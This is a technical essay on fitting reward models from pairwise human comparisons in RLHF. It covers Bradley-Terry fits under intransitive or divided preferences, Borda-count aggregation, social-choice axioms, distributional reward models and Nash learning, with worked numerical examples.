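Developers can give each prompt a zero point by including a fixed response, or anchor, in the comparisons and measuring the other responses from it, much as DeepMind did with Sparrow's phantom option. A positive score then means "better than the anchor", which makes thresholds meaningful. Scores are comparable across prompts only if the anchor is equally good for every prompt, which is hard to arrange. A refusal, for example, is a much better answer to a request for a weapon than to a cooking question.

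Comparisons across prompts replace the separate offset for each prompt with a single constant shared by all the prompts they connect. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, these comparisons also produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The gain was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and randomly sampled pairs were about as similar as pairs chosen for their similarity.

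Comparing two nearly identical responses reveals little about how the network should score responses. If one feature has a weight of 1 and two responses differ by 0.1 on it, their comparison provides $0.1^2 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$ units of information about the weight. A difference of 2.4 provides about 0.44 units, even though the outcome of that comparison is more predictable.

However, this evidence comes from simulated annotators. A reward model can compare a poem with tax advice by subtracting two scores, but a person asked which is better may not know what the question means. And if the simulating models were trained on comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually are, their scores contained the per-prompt offsets that the comparisons across prompts were supposed to determine.

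Ratings could in principle set a common zero point across prompts, because a 4 out of 5 is the same label on every prompt. But raters are inconsistent with each other, which is the problem that made comparisons attractive. A reasonable compromise would use ratings only to place each prompt's responses roughly on the scale and comparisons to order them, though the two sometimes contradict each other.

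None of these remedies can distinguish a divided population from a mostly indifferent one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no estimator can make this distinction from anonymous binary answers, and proposes asking the same annotator more than once. In the example above, people would give the same answer about A and C both times in 68% of cases in the divided population and 54% in the mostly indifferent one. The method fails if annotators repeat their first answer from memory. Allowing ties is cheaper, but *TODO* (2024) notes that the standard DPO loss cannot handle them.

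*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that anonymous comparisons cannot determine the average reward over users. Even for a single pair, a 60% win rate could mean that everyone has a score gap of 0.41, or that 20% of users have a gap of 10 and the rest are indifferent, which makes the average gap about 2.0. Response times, however, may reveal the strength of a preference.

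*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and response times together can determine the average preference if people decide by drift-diffusion. In that model, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations, at an average rate that reflects the strength of the preference, until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. If an indifferent person averages 1 second, someone with a gap of 0.41 averages 0.99 seconds and someone with a gap of 10 averages 0.2 seconds. A minority with strong preferences would produce a cluster of very fast answers.

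The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning the same degree of caution, although the paper acknowledges that caution may vary between annotators and over time. A more basic difficulty for language models is that annotators may spend minutes reading two long responses, so a difference of less than a second in decision time would be hard to detect.

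## What the fit recovers when preferences do not follow the model

Suppose that A beats B 10–5 and B beats C 10–5, but C beats A 12–3. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can put the winner ahead in all three pairs. Maximum likelihood still returns finite scores. The win totals are 13 for A, 15 for B and 17 for C, and the fit ranks the items C, B, A, with adjacent scores about 0.18 apart.

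Now let judges compare A with B and B with C 150 times each, at the same win rates, and C with A only 15 times as before. The fit then ranks the items A, B, C, with gaps of about 0.47:

| | Observed rate | Fitted rate, 15 comparisons of every pair | Fitted rate, 150, 150 and 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 66.7% | 45.5% | 61.5% |
| B beats C | 66.7% | 45.5% | 61.5% |
| C beats A | 80.0% | 58.9% | 28.2% |

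The win rates are the same in both versions, so the ranking reversed only because the pairs were compared in different proportions. With 27 comparisons of each of the first two pairs, all three scores would be equal. Collecting more data in the same proportions would shrink the standard errors but leave the scores unchanged. If the Bradley-Terry model held, the proportions would affect the precision of the estimates but not the values they approach.

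### The closest model, weighted by pair

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fit is aiming for in such cases. Let $p$ be the true probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$, and let $q = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ be the probability under the reward model. With unlimited data, the usual loss equals

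$$\text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\left[p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

The expected negative log-likelihood is a constant plus the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often judges compare them. The constant comes from the judges' inconsistency, which no reward function can reduce. If some reward function reproduces every true probability, the average divergence can reach zero. Otherwise the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence, and which model that is depends on how often judges compare each pair.

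In the example, the scores that rank C first have a divergence of 0.091 on each of the first two pairs and 0.101 on the third. The scores that rank A first have 0.006 on each of the first two and 0.579 on the third. With equal weights, the scores that rank C first have the lower average, 0.094 against 0.197, so the fit puts C first. When each of the first two pairs has ten times the weight of the third, the averages are 0.091 and 0.033, and the fit puts A first despite the large error on the rare third pair. Gopalan and colleagues found the same weighting in DPO, in a case where the misfit came from a policy that was too limited.

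Developers rarely choose this mix deliberately. It depends on which language model wrote the responses and how developers sampled from it, so changing the sampling could reorder the fitted scores even if people's preferences stayed the same.

A cycle can also leave the fitted scores unchanged, because they depend only on each item's total wins when the number of comparisons per pair is fixed. With 15 comparisons of every pair, the item that the cycle favors in each pair wins 3.17 more comparisons than the fitted model predicts. Each item gains these wins against one opponent and loses as many against the other, so its total stays the same.

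Pukdee and colleagues used this fact to test their theorem. They generated comparisons from a known reward function over 16 items, then shifted the win probabilities around cycles of three without changing the best-fitting scores. A small network trained on each version gave these average errors in its predicted win probabilities:

| Comparisons | Model holds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
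| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors shrank about equally in both versions. With the cycles present, the network still found the best-fitting scores, but those scores could not reproduce the true probabilities. This confirms the theorem. But Pukdee and colleagues constructed cycles that cancel out under one particular mix of pairs, so the result doesn't show that the fit generally recovers the scores when preferences do not follow the model.

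### Winners and losers drawn independently

The same paper gives a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is certain to fit. Imagine that each comparison comes from drawing a winner from one distribution, $p_+(y \mid x)$, and a loser from another, $p_-(y \mid x)$, independently of each other. The record "$y$ beat $y'$" then has probability $p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)$. Dividing by the probability of the reverse record gives the odds that $y$ beats $y'$:

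$$\frac{\gamma(y)}{\gamma(y')}, \qquad \text{where } \gamma(y) = \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

This is a ratio of two strengths, so the Bradley-Terry model holds, with reward $r(x,y) = \log \gamma(y)$. If the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the loser is equally likely to be any of them, their strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

Developers can meet this condition by taking all the winners from a good generator and all the losers from a bad one. The reward then measures how much more typical a response is of the good generator than of the bad one, so it also reflects any differences in style that have nothing to do with quality.

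Editing a bad answer into a good one can violate the condition, because the winner then depends on the loser. Suppose editors cut a long answer down to a short one, add missing warnings to the short one, and expand the version with warnings back into the long one. Each editor prefers the new version to the old one, so the three records form a cycle. Meta's annotators edited chosen responses for Llama 3, so the concern applies to real training data.

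However, dependence between winner and loser is only a warning sign. In the original three-item example, the model fitted perfectly even though no item was ever compared with itself, which breaks independence. In the other direction, Pukdee and colleagues proved the weaker result that whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, some independent process would give the same win probabilities. They add that testing independence is difficult for data as complex as text.

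### Four training sets and one test set

Pukdee and colleagues also compared four real preference datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a reward model to 10,000 comparisons, using a weighted sum of fixed internal representations from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested every reward model on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, with labels from another reward model.

They explain the results by margin and connectivity. Margin is the size of the reward gaps, since wide gaps keep their sign despite estimation errors. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in the test. Writing $\Delta r$ for a reward gap, it is

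$$\min_{r,\, \tilde r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta \tilde r)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta \tilde r)^2\big]},$$

where $r$ and $\tilde r$ are any two different reward functions of the permitted kind. If the value is near zero, two reward functions can almost agree on the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the test pairs, so the data give little reason to prefer either. For a plain list of items, it reduces to the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, up to a constant.

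| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, which may explain their low connectivity to a test of general instructions. But the best training set comes from the same source as the test set, which may explain its lead as much as its margin does. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin.

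The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback against its own test set was about 0.0009, perhaps because 10,000 comparisons cover thousands of dimensions sparsely. In the synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy was not always good when connectivity was high.

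### How often judgements form cycles

Even a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will produce some cycles by chance. If three items have scores a gap $g$ apart, and the judge compares each pair once, the probability of a cycle is

$$2\,\sigma(g)^2\,\sigma(-2g).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each pair among three items is compared once, the probability of a cycle is 25% when the items are equal, 13% when adjacent items differ by 1 in log-strength, and 3% when they differ by 2. A raw cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the items were and how consistently the judge answers.

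Most of the available rates come from language models acting as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two GPT models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used two public preference datasets.

| Judge | Material | Cycle rate |
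|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 | 10.8% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. For instance, *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a set of three answers as untestable when one answer wins both of the first two comparisons. This excludes some sets that could not have formed a cycle, which raises the reported rate of cycles.

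Xu and colleagues' figures are the most informative because the team showed each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when all three answers came from models of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart.

Fewer cycles do not always mean better judgement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that language model judges that ranked two responses directly became both more accurate and more intransitive when they reasoned step by step first.

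Researchers need repeated comparisons of the same pair to separate real cycles from chance. The usual criterion is weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Scores can predict the majority verdict on every pair only if this condition holds. The Bradley-Terry model requires a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity.

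Another criterion allows a judge's ranking to vary from one occasion to the next, as long as each ranking is consistent in itself. The win rates must then satisfy

$$P(\text{A beats B}) + P(\text{B beats C}) - P(\text{A beats C}) \le 1$$

for every three items, taken in any order. The opening example gives $0.67 + 0.67 - 0.20 = 1.13$, so no mixture of consistent rankings has exactly these rates, although with 15 comparisons per pair the excess could easily be chance. The two criteria can disagree. A judge who uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often satisfies the inequality, but the majority verdicts form a cycle.

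Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in people in 1969, and later studies reported them in honey bees and gray jays. But *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of many datasets in which violations of transitivity were relatively scarce. Some reported violations may depend on how intransitivity is measured. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the study's index of intransitivity was not based on a model of choice, and they reclassified its participants using the two criteria above.

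*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* illustrates the usual design, with five items, all ten pairs and 15 choices per pair. As the title indicates, even people with unusually unstable choices could have transitive preferences. Such experiments need far more repetition than preference datasets for language models contain. InstructGPT's labelers ranked whole sets of responses, so they could not have recorded a cycle.

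Language models are easier to question repeatedly. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applied both criteria to ten Llama models, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both at once. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested strong transitivity on seven other open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, which covered city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes, and people a runaway car might hit. They violated strong transitivity in every task, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

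Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings. They estimated how many rankings best explained each model's choices, and the effective number ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. A larger number does not necessarily indicate competing values. OLMo 3 7B reached 4.9 on city populations, which have one correct order, so the extra rankings there probably describe patterns of error. Both Gemma models needed only one ranking for city populations despite failing the transitivity test. With many repetitions, a test can detect violations too small to justify a more complicated model. Correlated errors could also break strong transitivity. None of the items were responses to prompts.

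Passing a test is also weak evidence, because failure to find a violation may only mean that the data are scarce, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. He instead assumes intransitivity and tests whether the data reject it. For the original three-item example, in which A beats C 12–3, his statistic is 3.40, below the 4.23 needed to reject it at the 5% level. Those 45 comparisons therefore do not establish even weak transitivity, although they fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

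### Models that allow cycles

A general preference model estimates the probability that one response beats another without first giving each a score. The simplest version is a network that reads both responses together, which requires a separate evaluation for every pair. In a model that Yifan Zhang and others published in 2025, each response instead gets a vector, and a formula combines two vectors into log-odds. With two numbers per response, $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$, the log-odds can be

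$$a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, as it should. With A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.69) and C = (−1, −1.39), the formula gives log-odds of 0.69 for A over B, 0.69 for B over C and 1.39 for C over A, which match the cyclic record.

Cycles in the observed rates may be due to chance, and a flexible model will reproduce those as readily as real ones. Fang and colleagues describe methods that limit this flexibility by imposing some other structure on the table of win probabilities. General preference models also provide no reward for a policy to maximize, so developers need another objective.

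Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and others introduced for language models, treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy gives a response, and the preference model determines the chance that one response beats the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, the equilibrium policy gives response A 26% of the time, B 47% and C 26%. Each of the three responses wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

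By comparison, a policy that maximizes the fitted Bradley-Terry reward always gives C under the even schedule, although B beats C two times in three. Under the uneven schedule it always gives A, which loses to C four times in five. The equilibrium depends only on the win rates, so the schedule of comparisons does not affect it once those rates are estimated accurately. IPO lacks this property because it maximizes the average chance of winning against a fixed mix of opponents, and so still reduces each response to one number.

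Nash learning takes more work because training must keep evaluating pairs of responses as both sides of the game change. The resulting policy may also answer the same question differently each time, for no reason a user could see. If preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is the highest-scoring response, so the additional work gains nothing.

### Keeping the single score

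Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, accept that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong and try to reduce the random error in its fit. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model of preferences. It then fits the ordinary model with a loss in three parts:

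$$\text{loss on real labels} - \text{loss on predicted labels, same pairs} + \text{loss on predicted labels, new pairs}.$$

The auxiliary model predicts the labels, and the reference policy generates the new pairs. If the reference policy also generated the original pairs, the last two parts have the same average, so they cancel out in the long run. In a finite dataset, their difference corrects for an unrepresentative mix of pairs.

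This correction matters mainly when the model is wrong. At the best fit of a correct model, the expected gradient is zero on every pair, so it hardly matters which pairs are sampled. In the cyclic example, a higher score for A would better fit its results against B, but a lower one would better fit its results against C. The estimate therefore shifts with the mix of pairs that happen to be sampled, and VRPO reduces that part of the error. It does not remove the misfit, because with unlimited data VRPO and the ordinary loss give the same scores. VRPO would still rank C, B, A under the even schedule.

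On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a GPT model as the judge, VRPO's responses beat those of nine other methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons, and standard DPO's in 78–81%. The gains were smaller on Reddit summaries, where the reference policy was not the one that had produced the original pairs. Ye and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model fails on Anthropic's data, since earlier methods worked best when set to assume that 10% of the labels were flipped. Random flips move win probabilities toward 50% without creating cycles, so the experiment doesn't show how VRPO handles intransitive preferences. VRPO also requires training a second model and sampling extra responses.

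Some direct evidence supports the view that one score is enough, at least for ranking. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. They then compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The resulting ranking had a Kendall rank correlation of 86.3% with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, compared with 82.1% for a ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent.

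Averaging over many instructions lets cycles on individual prompts cancel out. Reinforcement learning doesn't benefit from this averaging because it uses the score of each response to each prompt. It is reassuring that GPT-4-Turbo's cycles on individual prompts were uncommon and occurred most often among models of similar quality, where choosing the wrong response probably does the least harm.

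## What one score does with annotators who disagree

Fitting a single score per response also means combining the judgements of people who disagree, though each may be perfectly consistent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. It proves that the Bradley-Terry fit combines conflicting judgements in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count.

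### Average win rates

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against the other candidates:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big].$$

The fitted scores rank responses in exactly this order if the number of comparisons is unlimited, every response has its own free score, and judges compare all pairs equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the third condition. Some responses may appear more often than others, provided that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The average is then taken over that distribution.

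The proof is short. At the maximum of the likelihood, each response's expected wins equal its actual wins, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = f(u_y), \qquad f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(t - u_{y'})\big].$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. With an uneven schedule, ranking by Borda count and ranking by score can give different orders, as they did in Zermelo's unfinished tournament.

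Suppose annotators compare a blunt answer (A), a tactful one (B) and an evasive one (C). Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their own ranking.

| | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

A wins a majority against each of the others, so it is what voting theory calls the Condorcet winner. But B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so the fit ranks B first, with a score 0.31 above A's. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply the odds of B over A by about 21.

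C is nobody's favourite, but including it moves B ahead of A. This happens because the Borda count uses the distance between A and B in a ranking as a measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other, and only the minority ranks C between them.

This also gives annotators a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of the majority falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first. Paid annotators who see a few random pairs have little motive or opportunity to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers to a political question might have both.

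### When the average utility differs

Whether B deserves to win depends on how much people care, which rankings do not show. Here are two sets of utilities that produce the same rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 40% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to the 60%, mild preference | 3.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average over everyone | 1.86 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to the 60%, strong preference | 10 | 3 | 2 |
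| Average over everyone | 6 | 3 | 2 |

If the majority's preference for A is mild, the minority's strong dislike outweighs it, and B has the highest average utility. If the majority's preference is strong, A's average is twice B's, but the comparisons and the fitted scores stay the same. The second case, simplified from an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, shows that the fit can order responses incorrectly by average utility even when the majority favours the response with the higher average in every pair.

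Their best-known example is a chatbot that helps students with college applications. Most users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

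A response's Borda count is also an average over annotators, in this case of the response's percentile in each annotator's own ranking. Percentiles run from 0 to 1 for every annotator, so a favourite response counts the same whether it would change the annotator's life or is only slightly better than the alternatives. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to such people could be quite dangerous.

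The fit does recover the order of the average utilities when hidden context adds independent random noise to each response's utility, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Careless mistakes match this description fairly well, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because the disagreement there is about one kind of answer and depends on who is asking.

### Scores that carry a distribution

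Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each response. In one version the network gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chosen response wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law with zero correlation. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed utility values. In both, a response gets a wide distribution if its results against much better and much worse rivals are closer to even than a single score would predict.

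They first tested the idea on alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. Above 0.8, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average utility therefore rises steadily throughout, but the Borda count drops at 0.8 from 0.90 to 0.45. Ordinary scores followed the Borda count, and the distributional model correctly showed high variance above 0.8.

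The main experiment used Anthropic's comparisons, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The prompt often indicates which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on pairs of answers, one safe and one "jailbroken", meaning that a trick had led a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

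| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

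The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution instead of its mean. Harmful but helpful answers have wide distributions because the two standards disagree about them, so their 1st percentile is low. The models could also detect that the data mixed two standards. The share of variation in utility that the text itself explained was 0.53 for the mixed data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate parts. (The ten-value version gave 0.41, compared with 0.63 and 0.53.)

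The relabelling made the conflict harder to resolve than it is in the original data, and the tests covered only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them. Caution is also the wrong response to some disagreements. In the Pell Grant example, the low end of the distribution reflects wealthy users' annoyance, so a cautious score would still be higher for an answer that leaves the grant out.

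### A preference that everyone shares

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, conditions that a fair rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the result must rank it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that ranking. The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate pairwise majority consistency. In the example above, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the fit gives B, A, C.

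Reward models do not have a free score for every response, however. Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, with annotators who each apply their own weights. They proved that the Bradley-Terry fit can then violate both axioms, even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking. The proof covers a wide family of convex losses and uses six responses. For the Bradley-Terry loss, four are enough:

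| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to 60% of annotators | Value to the other 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.011 |
| F | 11 | 0 | 11 | −22 | 0.23 |
| G | 1 | 40 | 81 | −42 | 0.50 |

The majority values each point of detail at 1 and each point of warmth at 2. The minority wants short, neutral answers and values a point of detail at −2 and a point of warmth at −1. Answer E has one point less detail and one point more warmth than answer D, so everyone prefers E, but the fit ranks D above E.

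This happens because ten extra points of detail win 60% of comparisons (F against D), and so do forty extra points of warmth (G against D). The fit therefore gives a point of warmth about half the weight of a point of detail. The unanimous preference for E has little influence because the two responses in that comparison are so similar. This failure could not occur with only three responses. With three, either two weights can give them any scores, as in the unrestricted case, or the responses lie on a line, and people who agree on one pair then agree on all of them.

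The error in this example is tiny, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it would shift the odds between D and E by only 11%. Real reward models also learn their features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues cite a later extension of the result to richer reward functions, and acknowledge that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. The theorem shows that the guarantee is missing, but not how often this matters.

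Replacing every judgement with the majority's verdict restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that no rule for weighted-sum rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality from majority verdicts alone. Their rule satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights can place there and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. It also keeps every unanimous preference. In the example, it returns G, F, E, D. However, the rule determines only an order, and KL-penalized training also needs the sizes of the gaps between rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real data, but still violates them in some cases.

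### Near-duplicate responses

Because the Borda count measures success against a typical rival, it depends on which rivals happen to be in the sample. Return to the blunt, tactful and evasive answers, and suppose the language model writes several versions of each, with annotators split evenly between versions of the same answer. If a fraction $c$ of the sample is evasive, the average win rate of blunt answers exceeds that of tactful ones by

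$$0.1 - 0.5c.$$

Blunt answers come first if evasive answers make up less than a fifth of the sample, and tactful answers come first if evasive answers make up more. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. Which answer comes first depends on how often the language model paraphrases the evasive answer, which no annotator likes best.

Ariel Procaccia and others proved in 2025 that the Bradley-Terry fit is not robust to such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues explain that with a robust fit, a sufficiently close copy would get almost the same score as the original, and adding it would hardly change any other score. Procaccia and his co-authors made the fit robust by weighting the likelihood. Each response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. A comparison between $y$ and $y'$ is then weighted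 by $w(y)\,w(y')$, and a ridge penalty uses the same response weights.

For example, if responses A, B and C are at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1, their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Adding a near-copy of C at 0.92 splits C's weight into 0.16 and 0.09 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Without the weights, the combined share of C and its near-copy would be half the sample, up from a third for C alone.

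The proof assumes that responses close together in the space have similar win probabilities. That is plausible for paraphrases, but two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in a single digit and lie very close together, yet every competent annotator will prefer the correct one. The method also requires developers to choose a similarity measure, and different measures give different weights.

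### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility can be lost. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. They assume that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same reliability $\kappa$, which multiplies utility differences.

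Halpern and colleagues summarize the bounds. With at least three responses and no KL penalty, the policy always gives the Borda winner. Its worst-case distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most of order $\kappa^2$. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee distortion below about $\kappa/2$. Nash learning achieves that limit, and it keeps the guarantee under a KL penalty when compared with the best policy equally close to the reference.

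More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because, like judges who make no errors, they reveal less about how much they care. At $\kappa = 20$, utility differences of 0.1 and 1 give win rates of 88% and almost 100%, which are hard to tell apart once everyone's answers are pooled. Suppose that 43% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while 57% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. At $\kappa = 20$, B wins 50.2% of comparisons. A policy that always gives B has an average utility of 0.057, while one that always gives A has 0.43, or 7.5 times as much.

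These figures are for the worst case and are a poor guide to typical prompts, where most people may want roughly the same thing. Assuming that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 is also an ethical choice, since it limits how much any one person's stake can count.

### Why practice works anyway

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute the fit's success, even though it can break so many rules, to the way developers collect data. Usually at most one person labels each pair, so the observed win rate is either 0 or 1. A response's Borda count is then proportional to the number of rivals it beat, which is its score under the Copeland rule, another voting rule. If one response beat all of its rivals, it gets the highest score, and the fit satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

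This is correct, but the "majority" on each pair is now a single person. In the example of blunt, tactful and evasive answers, 60% of annotators prefer A in each of its two comparisons. With one randomly chosen annotator per pair, A, the majority's choice, wins both in only 36% of datasets. B wins both of its comparisons in 40%, and the remaining 24% are cycles. A reward network also generalizes across prompts. If thousands of prompts offer a choice between blunt and tactful answers, their labels are in effect many votes on the same question, and the argument from single labels no longer applies. A simpler explanation for the success of RLHF is that on most prompts people agree about which answers are clearly bad.

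For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote before fitting. In the example, A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already use majority votes to remove noise. The vote also removes the minority's labels, so the fitted scores are the same whether 40% or 4% of annotators dislike the blunt answer, and whether they dislike it mildly or find it insulting.

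Xiao and colleagues also argue that a language model should be judged by its whole distribution of responses. They propose three criteria for that distribution. Two require it to preserve the ratios between preferences where possible, and the third requires fairness between groups. RLHF meets the first two but fails the third.

### Whether one average should decide

With balanced comparisons and a flexible network, the fit estimates an increasing function of the average win rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that DPO has the same aggregation problem, because it changes how developers represent the reward but not whose preferences count. Whether a chatbot should follow the average win rate is an ethical question that more data cannot answer.

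The best argument for a single average is that a model often has to give one answer without knowing who is asking. The Borda count tends to choose an answer that few people strongly object to, and it prevents a small group from dominating by claiming to have very strong preferences. Where disagreement comes from carelessness or ignorance, pooling the judgements cancels errors, and preserving every view would be a mistake. Personal reward models can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

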